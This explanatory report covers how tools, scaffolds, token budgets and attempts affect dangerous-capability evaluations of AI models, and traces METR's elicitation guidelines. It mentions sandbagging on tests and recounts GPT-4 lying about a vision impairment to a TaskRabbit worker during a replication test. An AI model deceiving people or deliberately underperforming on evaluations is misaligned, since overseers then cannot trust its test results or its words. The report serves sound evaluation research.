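# Tool access requirements in dangerous-capability testing: developer frameworks and UK and US government evaluations

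## What does a claim that a model cannot do something rest on?

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it, for example by breaking into a computer network or guiding the development of a biological weapon. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to text. Developers test their models, usually before release, and governments test them too. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this for the UK government. The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

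Developers use the results of dangerous-capability tests when making decisions about release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model that stays below the thresholds can be released with lighter protection, so the choice of safeguards can depend heavily on a negative finding, in which testers gave the model a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and it failed.

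A safety case is one way to spell out what follows from that failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases. The simplest kind for AI rests on an inability claim, which is that the model could not do a specified harmful thing even without safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, testers make this argument implicitly whenever they use a capability test to show that a system is safe.

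### What the model has to work with

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To do more, it needs tools, which are external functions it can call, such as a command line, a code interpreter, a web browser or specialist software. It also needs a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of its tool calls. In a hacking exercise, for instance, the scaffold sends the model a description of the target and a list of tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a test machine, adds the output to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, which caps how much text it may read and produce in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that chooses its own sequence of actions in this way is called an agent.

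A model's affordances are what its setup lets it use, including tools, permissions, network access, time, tokens and the number of attempts. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its current affordances from what it can do with those it could obtain. They suggest that a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but could do so with a web browser by finding a calculator page. A tester who supplied no browser would correctly record a failure, but that result would not show that the model will also fail for users who have one.

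A model may have a tool but lack permission to use all of its functions. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research describes a system that can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. If a tester records only that the model "had web access", readers cannot tell whether it was scored with permission to publish or only to read.

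Elicitation is the work testers or users do after training to bring out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as improving prompts, tools and scaffolds, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. If testers do too little of this, the model scores below what a relevant user could get from it, which is called under-elicitation.

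### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Write s(m,a) for the score of model m on a set of test tasks under affordances a, and T for the score that corresponds to the capability threshold. Any one test uses one setup, a_test. If the model fails, the tester has learned that

s(m,a_test) < T.

The inability claim is much wider. It concerns a threat actor, the kind of person or group, with stated skills and resources, whose use of the model is in question. Let A be the set of all setups that this actor could supply. The claim is then

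max s(m,a) < T, over every a in A.

As long as a_test belongs to A, its score cannot be higher than the maximum. Leaving chance variation aside, one score at or above T therefore refutes the inability claim, while one score below T leaves open whether another setup would reach it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can give lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way of telling whether elicitation has reached its best. It cites GPT-4 Turbo, which went from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaw to 71% on a single attempt after a change of scaffold.

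Let g be the difference between the maximum score and the tested score. A failed test supports the inability claim only if s(m,a_test) + g < T, but the test does not measure g. A tester can try to make g small or argue that it is small enough.

To support a claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators need to test it with the strongest setup that the threat actor could realistically put together. That setup depends on the actor, since malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) notes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a template for cyber risk with AISI co-authors, would accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated actors but ask for state-of-the-art elicitation for others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the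 effort that a motivated bad actor would make as its standard, but concedes that there is always some further way to raise the score, and so no clear point at which to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse than their remark on upper bounds suggests. Testers need only find what human attackers could find, which is less than everything the model can do. Testers may even have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training. Failure under a setup stronger than anything in A is better evidence than failure under a setup in A, but only as long as nobody gains the same advantage by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They wrote in 2024, however, that current tests were extremely likely to miss important threats or to under-elicit. They see no comparable standard for a model acting on its own against its developer's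 wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

The alternative is to leave g as it is and set an upper bound on it. The tester argues that everything left out of the test would add at most some margin M, and shows that s(m,a_test) + M < T. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, expect developers to need such a margin anyway, because testers will not find the best scaffold for a given task. Lowering T has the same effect as raising M, so Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to cover improvements that testers did not know about. M is a guess unless the tester can justify it, for example with records of how much new tools have raised scores on similar tasks.

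A also grows after the test, because a better scaffold published next year will work with models already in use. Clymer and colleagues say developers can either leave a margin wide enough to cover such progress or commit to watching for it and withdrawing the model if necessary. A developer that has published the weights, or lost control of them, can no longer withdraw the model, so it has only the first option.

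### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 50 hacking tasks and sets its threshold at ten solved (20%). The threat actor is a small criminal group that can write its own scaffold and has a few thousand dollars to spend. The developer tests the same model in three setups.

| Setup | Solved | Score | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
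| Chat window, no tools | 3 of 50 | 6% | The model scored below the threshold in a chat window. Nothing follows yet about the group. |
| Command line | 9 of 50 | 18% | The model came close to the threshold. The inability claim has no usable margin. |
| Command line, ten times the token budget | 17 of 50 | 34% | The inability claim is false for this group. |

In the chat test, the model scores 14 points below the threshold. To claim that the model lacks the capability, the developer would have to show that tools, scaffolds and larger budgets together add less than 14 points, which a chat test doesn't measure. Command-line access alone then adds 12 points, leaving the score only 2 points below the threshold.

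At 18% the model is still below the 20% threshold, and a developer that stopped testing there could truthfully report that its model had failed a test with tools. But one more solved task would have put the score at the threshold. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about five points, so the result does not show that the model's underlying success rate is below 20% even in this setup.

The third run settles the question for the criminal group, despite the two earlier failures. Those failures may still matter for a different actor. If a person with no technical skill can only ever use the chat window, the 6% score is the relevant one, and the developer then has to show that such a person can't get access to anything more. The 34% score is not an upper limit either, since a hundred times the budget might raise it.

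Scores of 6%, 8% and 8% from the same three setups would have been far more reassuring. If scores stay well below the threshold and barely rise as the affordances grow, that is some evidence that g is small, at least along the dimensions that the developer varied.

Readers need to know which setup produced which number, and often they do not. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is only a claim about a test configuration. They audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

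### Why more tools can mean a lower score

A claim that a model cannot do something is a claim about its best score across all setups, and the setup with the most tools may not produce that score. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) reports a test of six models on 500 easy factual questions, asked once with no tool and once with a related tool that the question did not require. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were hardly affected, and adding one sentence of instruction recovered most of the lost answers, so this looks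 like a configuration fault that a careful tester could find and fix.

Tools can hurt performance on longer tasks, partly by giving the model more text to read. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), four models that edited documents over many steps did 6% worse on average with a basic set of file and code tools than without them, and read two to five times as many tokens. The scaffold was deliberately simple, and a better one might have reversed the result. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a drop of 11.49% for Gemini 3 when it used tools on simple problems well within its ability.

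*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, including tool use, on question-answering and arithmetic tasks. With a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, tool use alone beat the full set of five by 32% on the question-answering test, and a set of three did best on arithmetic. With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference almost disappeared. Tool use was also by far the most valuable of the five components, so the experiment doesn't justify leaving out a tool that the task needs. But it is evidence against treating every component switched on as full access. In a dangerous-capability test, full access has to mean the best configuration that testers can find, and they can find it only by trying several.

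### Safeguards and trustworthiness

A developer can argue that a model is safe on several grounds, one of which is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. Another is that the model could help with a weapon, for example, but filters and monitoring would stop it. Researchers call this a control argument. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harmful thing but claims that it would reliably refrain from doing it.

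If a model refuses a hacking task, the refusal is some evidence about how it behaves but almost none about what it can do, because a user may find a wording that the model accepts. A score that counts refusals as failures therefore understates capability. Testers call a failure spurious when its cause is easily fixed, such as a refusal or a broken tool.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, makes it harder to establish that a model cannot do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score shows inability only if the model was trying, and better tools do not guarantee that it was.

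*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones, for models past the thresholds, would have to argue that dangerous abilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. The AI Security Institute likewise says confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach a threshold. Capability testing remains necessary despite both changes. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, except that the testers now try to get the model past the safeguards. They still have to match real attackers, because a monitoring system that stops an agent with a poor scaffold and a small budget may not stop a better-equipped one.

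## How much do tools, agent software and token budgets change test results?

In experiments published in 2026, changing the scaffold, raising the token budget or allowing more attempts moved a model's score by between almost nothing and 28 percentage points. The effect depends on the model, the task and which part of the setup the tester changes.

### Having the tool at all

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of how much such changes improve results. It predates today's agents and is now mostly of historical interest. The paper used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate how much more training compute (the computation that goes into building a model) would have raised scores by the same amount. If a model without a tool needs five times as much training compute to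 match the score of a model with the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the techniques surveyed, which included prompting and fine-tuning as well as tools, had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

One of their examples was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights. Its developers had fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, using about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain from tools above 20. The figure is rough because the two models come from different families and differ in more than tools and compute. The ratio can also mislead when extra training hardly improves a score, because C′ then becomes very large even if the tool helped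 only a little.

The ratio doesn't make sense for agents, as Davidson and colleagues recognised. A model that can't run code will fail a task that requires running code, however much training it has had. If a tester leaves out a necessary tool, the model will therefore score near zero. No safety margin can sensibly correct that score, because it contains no information about how the model would do with the tool.

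Once a model has a command line, further tools can still help. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process repeatedly improved a scaffold that began with only a command line. With the resulting scaffold, the model scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. When Lin and colleagues examined the components separately, they found that the improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the software between the model and its tools, and not from changes to the model's standing instructions alone.

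### The choice of scaffold

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plans, acts, and then judges the answer and can ask for more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then uses tools to carry it out.

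These are the scores on the 86 harder questions:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus has the widest spread, at 28 points, but the table leaves out Claude runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the spread for Opus falls to 14 points. The true figure depends on how many of them would have succeeded.

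A bigger problem with the ReAct column is that its scores reflect different tools as well as a different scaffold. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Only the other two columns compare scaffolds with identical tools. Between those two, Opus's scores differ by about one point and Sonnet's by about three, and either difference could be due to chance. Haiku, the weakest of the five models, scores 26 points lower with the planner-then-executor scaffold, while Gemini scores 11 points higher with it.

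Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and rejected the prediction largely because Opus's scores varied widely on the harder questions. But that variation comes from the comparison in which the tools differed as well as the scaffold. With identical tools, the prediction holds among the three Claude models but not for Gemini, which is also a leading model. All the runs had reasoning switched off, so they are weak evidence of how much the scaffold matters when reasoning is on.

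The more elaborate scaffolds did better without using more computation. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 for the others, and also produced the most text.

### How well very simple scaffolds do

On some coding benchmarks, a very simple scaffold now performs about as well as any other. The best-known example is mini-SWE-agent, roughly 100 lines of Python that give the model a command line and run it in a loop. The SWE-bench team uses it to compare models on equal terms. In July 2025 the SWE-bench site announced that mini-SWE-agent had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. On 1 September 2026 the top three entries in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public ranking, all used mini-SWE-agent and scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The scaffold stayed small while the best score rose by 32 points, so most of the rise probably came from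 better models.

Barbaste and colleagues likewise note that mini-SWE-agent performs in the same range as systems about a thousand times its size, though developers reported these figures themselves, for different models and at different dates. A score of 97% leaves only three percentage points for any other scaffold to add, so the benchmark can no longer measure whether elaborate scaffolds help the best models.

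METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes a more direct comparison in its note *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the specialised coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, and again in METR's simpler default scaffolds. The specialised agents did not seem to do any better. Unlike the leaderboard figures, this test compares different scaffolds with the same model, but it covers only two models, both from 2025.

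Testers probably lose little by using a plain loop and a command line when they test a recent model on a coding task. The GAIA results suggest this may not hold for other kinds of task or for weaker models.

### Scaffolds in tests of behaviour

Scaffolds also affect tests of how a model behaves. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. On average, ReAct lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, as did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and then combines the answers.

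Much of that drop may have little to do with safety. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the model worked on the parts without seeing them. A scaffold can alter a test in this way without the tester noticing. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

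The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These benchmarks do not measure dangerous capabilities, and the scaffolds had no external tools, so the small average effects of ReAct and the critic are weak evidence of how scaffolds would affect hacking or biology tests. The opposite effects on different models are harder to dismiss, because they appeared even on short questions with fixed answers.

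### Token budgets

The evidence that budgets matter is strongest for hacking tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular ran models from November 2025 and earlier on their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't process that much text at once, so AISI's scaffold compressed the earlier history during the run.

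In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a small criminal group could easily afford one. Testers pay more because they have to repeat many tasks several times. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

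A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. If the trend continues, a week-long task would take billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails a two-day task on 2.5 million tokens may just have run out. However, individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and human time is an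 imperfect measure of difficulty.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds outside hacking. They ran six models on five public benchmarks, using one simple scaffold and the same method throughout. Each model had five runs per task with feedback on its answers and five without. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, from three changes: a larger budget than usual, several submissions within a run, and ten short runs instead of one long run with the same total budget.

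| Benchmark | Budget raised from and to (tokens) | Larger budget | Several submissions | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
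| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Software tasks can need many tokens even though the table shows only small gains from larger budgets on the two software benchmarks. Testers already give those benchmarks large budgets, so most of the gain comes below the table's starting point. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Terminal-Bench scores were still rising slowly at 10 million tokens for all six models.

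On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual token budget is tiny, but one hundreds of times larger barely raised scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and say that a different scaffold might have produced gains on HealthBench that theirs did not. Their FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

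AISI tested ten models on its 71 hacking tasks. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so the scores at that budget are only lower bounds on what the models can do.

### Attempts and feedback

The number of attempts can mean how many answers a model submits in one run or how many times it starts the task from scratch. The model may or may not learn whether its last answer was right.

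Letting a model submit several times within one run raised scores on all five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested. The size of the gain sometimes depended on whether the model learned if each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

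The relevant figure depends on the harm. An attacker breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so a test with feedback is realistic. Someone who asks for help with a difficult laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks, if at all. A score that counts the best of several answers is too generous for them, because it assumes the user can recognise the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

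Restarting from scratch helped a lot on the two question-and-answer benchmarks and much less on the three where the model works with tools in a persistent environment. On those three, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because a run that is too short makes no progress. Newer models also gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore be wary of splitting it into many short attempts when testing a recent agent.

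### The size of a safety margin

The gains in this section overlap, so a developer can't add them up to find the margin M, its allowance for everything left out of the test. For example, a model that submits five answers also uses more tokens. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, but lacked the data to check.

For budgets, at least, there is a way to work out a figure. If each doubling adds δ points, and the threat actor can afford k times the tested budget, the margin for budget alone is

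M = δ × log₂(k).

This example assumes that δ, the gain from each doubling of the token budget, is three points, a number chosen only for illustration. A developer that tests with 2.5 million tokens when the actor can afford 50 million has k = 20, or 4.3 doublings, and so needs a margin of 13 points. AISI paid an average of $10 for 50 million tokens. If the actor would spend $1,000 on an attempt instead, the developer needs another 6.6 doublings, or 20 points, assuming the trend continues that far. Running the larger test would often cost less than defending a margin that large.

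The formula fails when a model solves nothing at the tested budget, because there is no slope to measure. The model could need twice that budget for its first success, or far more.

No such rule exists for scaffolds. With identical tools, switching between two reasonable scaffolds changed scores on the harder GAIA questions by about 1 point for Opus and 26 points for Haiku. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is cheap and shows whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. If the score changes little, a smaller margin is easier to defend.

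The margin also has to cover improvements that attackers make to their agents after the test. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most current audits neglect these improvements. They find that even a modest amount of computing power is enough to improve an agent meaningfully. Hacking suits repeated improvement because success is easy to verify and can be profitable.

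A gap measured on one model is a poor guide to the gap on another. Planner-then-executor was the best of the three scaffolds for Gemini and the worst for Haiku. Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones did and less from fresh starts, so a margin based on last year's model may be too small for budgets and too large for fresh starts. Gaps also transfer badly between tasks. A budget margin based on HealthBench would be less than one point, but on hacking tasks every model was still improving at 50 million tokens.

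## Where did the demand for full tool access come from?

The expectation that testers will look for a model's best setup grew largely out of one small project. In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave several versions of the model to ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team later became METR.

### The GPT-4 test

ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which means acquiring money and computers, setting up copies of itself and avoiding shutdown. None of this is possible without tools, so the testers had to build an agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, they ran the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In the test scenario, the program ran on a rented server with a small amount of money and access to a language model.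 Tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, making high-level plans and running a phishing attack on a particular person.

ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication. When OpenAI published the finding, it noted that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would have to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

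The tools were also crude. In the test's best-known episode, GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs). METR's *The TaskRabbit example* explains that ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand and typed back what was on the page. When the model planned to pass a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, the researcher inserted a hint that the worker could solve it. The last CAPTCHA expired before the model could submit the answer, plausibly because browsing by hand was so slow. The run is therefore an unreliable measure of capability, since the hint helped the model and the lack of a browsing tool may have kept it from succeeding.

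The system card also describes a tester who connected GPT-4 to a web search, a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool for checking whether a compound was on sale. With these tools, the model found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester chose a harmless starting point, but OpenAI noted that the same steps could work for dangerous compounds.

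### Separating the model's failures from the test's

Later in 2023 the team published a more systematic test, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The simplest agent had a command line and could write out its reasoning. The other three could also browse the web and delegate. The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and none of the eight hardest tasks.

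In these runs the testers no longer helped an agent that was stuck. When the model refused, they replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, then let the model continue. They also corrected errors in the browsing tool.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from autonomous replication, and that casual users were highly unlikely to get close without fine-tuning. They added that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because other people could write better scaffolds, build custom tools or fine-tune the model. They argued that anyone assessing a planned model should consider the most powerful agents that people might build from it.

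### METR's guidelines of March 2024

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for testers who want to act on that advice. The aim is a score that reflects what people could get from the model with a moderate amount of work, without testers doing all of that work. METR gives three reasons for not testing a model as it comes. Someone who steals or downloads the model can modify it, and users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is less likely to work if testers actively try to improve its performance.

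The guidelines require an agent that can at least reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for the model to process at once. METR also asks for basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. Beyond these minimums, testers should supply the best scaffold and tools available. METR expected developers to have much better agents than its own, with features such as more advanced browsing and better use of images. If testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they must use the one that performs best.

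The budget comes from a companion protocol, in which METR (2024) asks for at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. METR saw little point in going higher, because agents at the time made poor use of much larger budgets. Newer agents make better use of them, but the rule remains useful because it is tied to the cost of labour, not to a fixed number of tokens. In 2023 Anthropic estimated that eight hours of expert work cost about $1,000, so the rule would allow $2,000 for a task of that length. At the average price AISI paid in its 2026 hacking tests, $2,000 buys about 10 billion tokens, 200 times AISI's limit. Testers would seldom spend that much, since METR lets them stop early on hard tasks when the model is obviously unlikely to succeed.

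Testers then need two sets of tasks. They use the development set to improve the agent and the test set to produce the score, so that they do not tune the agent to the tasks that measure it. When the agent fails, they work out why and put the cause into one of three categories:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Besides refusals, examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and an agent that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left.
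- A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for instance.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task in question, but the fix might do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if testers tell it to check less, it may make more mistakes on other tasks.

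On the development set, testers look for the most important causes of failure, try to remove them through training or a better scaffold, and rerun the tasks. They must fix or work around every spurious failure. Beyond that, they can stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the top five causes if new types keep appearing.

The agent then attempts the test set. If a spurious failure occurs, testers must fix it and rerun the task, correct it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. They can correct tradeoffs as if they were spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and accept those that remain. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, called this procedure a protocol rather than a benchmark, which is usually just a set of data.

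The stopping rule keeps the work manageable. METR wanted a small team to finish an evaluation within about a month for less than $2 million, so that a developer could run ten a year for $20 million. But the rule does not require scores to have levelled off, so a team could deal with five causes of failure and stop even though the score had risen each time. The companion protocol has a more general criterion that should prevent this, which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better.

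### One failed run, sorted

Kinniment and colleagues describe a run in which a GPT-4 agent tried to obtain a student's university password by phishing. The student had consented, and the testers planned to intercept any emails. The run predates the guidelines, so the classification in this table is an illustration and not METR's own.

| What went wrong | Category | What the guidelines ask of testers |
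|---|---|---|
| The model refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. | Spurious | Override the refusals and continue. |
| The agent delegated the research without mentioning the student's university, and researched someone else with the same name. | Tradeoff | Correct the error and continue, or work on delegation beforehand and accept what remains. |
| The agent had an email account but signed up for web hosting with an invented address. | Real | Try to improve this on the development set, then let the failure stand. |
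| The agent kept clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page. | Spurious or tradeoff | Correct it if spurious. If it is a tradeoff, testers have a choice. |

METR lists repetitive behaviour as a spurious failure and persisting too long with an unpromising strategy as a tradeoff, and the clicking fits both descriptions. To count as spurious, a model error should be one that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct, and it should recur in much the same form. Loops probably qualify, since they ended more than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks. A tester has to break a loop and let the agent continue if the loop is spurious, but may be able to record a failure if it is a tradeoff.

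How to count the invented email address is also debatable. Agents often left out account details when they delegated work, and if that happened here, the failure is a tradeoff. Two careful teams could therefore get different scores from the same model, tools and budget.

### Checking the work

METR addresses such disputes by having a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. The testers must first summarize what happened in each failed run and why. The third party then checks that every remaining failure is real or a tradeoff, and that the testers have an acceptable reason for leaving it. For example, they may have tried to fix it on the development set without success, or it may never have appeared there.

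Under the guidelines, a low success rate on easy tasks is also a sign of poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set is a sign that testers have fitted the agent too closely to those tasks. Testers may exclude or repeat runs, but if this lowers the total score significantly, METR treats it as evidence of gaming.

A limitation that slightly weakens all of a model's reasoning may never appear in transcripts as an identifiable mistake, even if it would be easy to fix. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges that relying on transcripts can underestimate a model for this reason. It can also overestimate a model if testers treat real failures as spurious.

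At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR says in a footnote that the first statement doesn't require testers to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that brings large gains within a week. They only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so.

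One lucky setup is enough to refute a claim that a model cannot do something. A single criminal group may not try 100 strategies, but the users of a popular model will together try far more. The declaration is therefore better suited to a model that few people can reach than to one on general release. If a developer's team cannot get much more out of a model in a month, METR's companion protocol describes this as only "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may have missed a simple trick, or general progress in agents may make the gains easy later. Ideally, METR would have a second team try to beat the score, and would compare forecasts of the model's performance with what people later achieve.

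METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", a caveat that applies to the minimum set of tools and the rule of five causes as much as to the categories.

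### From METR to company policy and Seoul

Companies had begun to adopt the idea before METR wrote its guidelines. In September 2023 ARC Evals, which later became METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It proposed that developers state in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to keep building larger models, and how they would test for them. Anthropic released the first such policy that month and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it.

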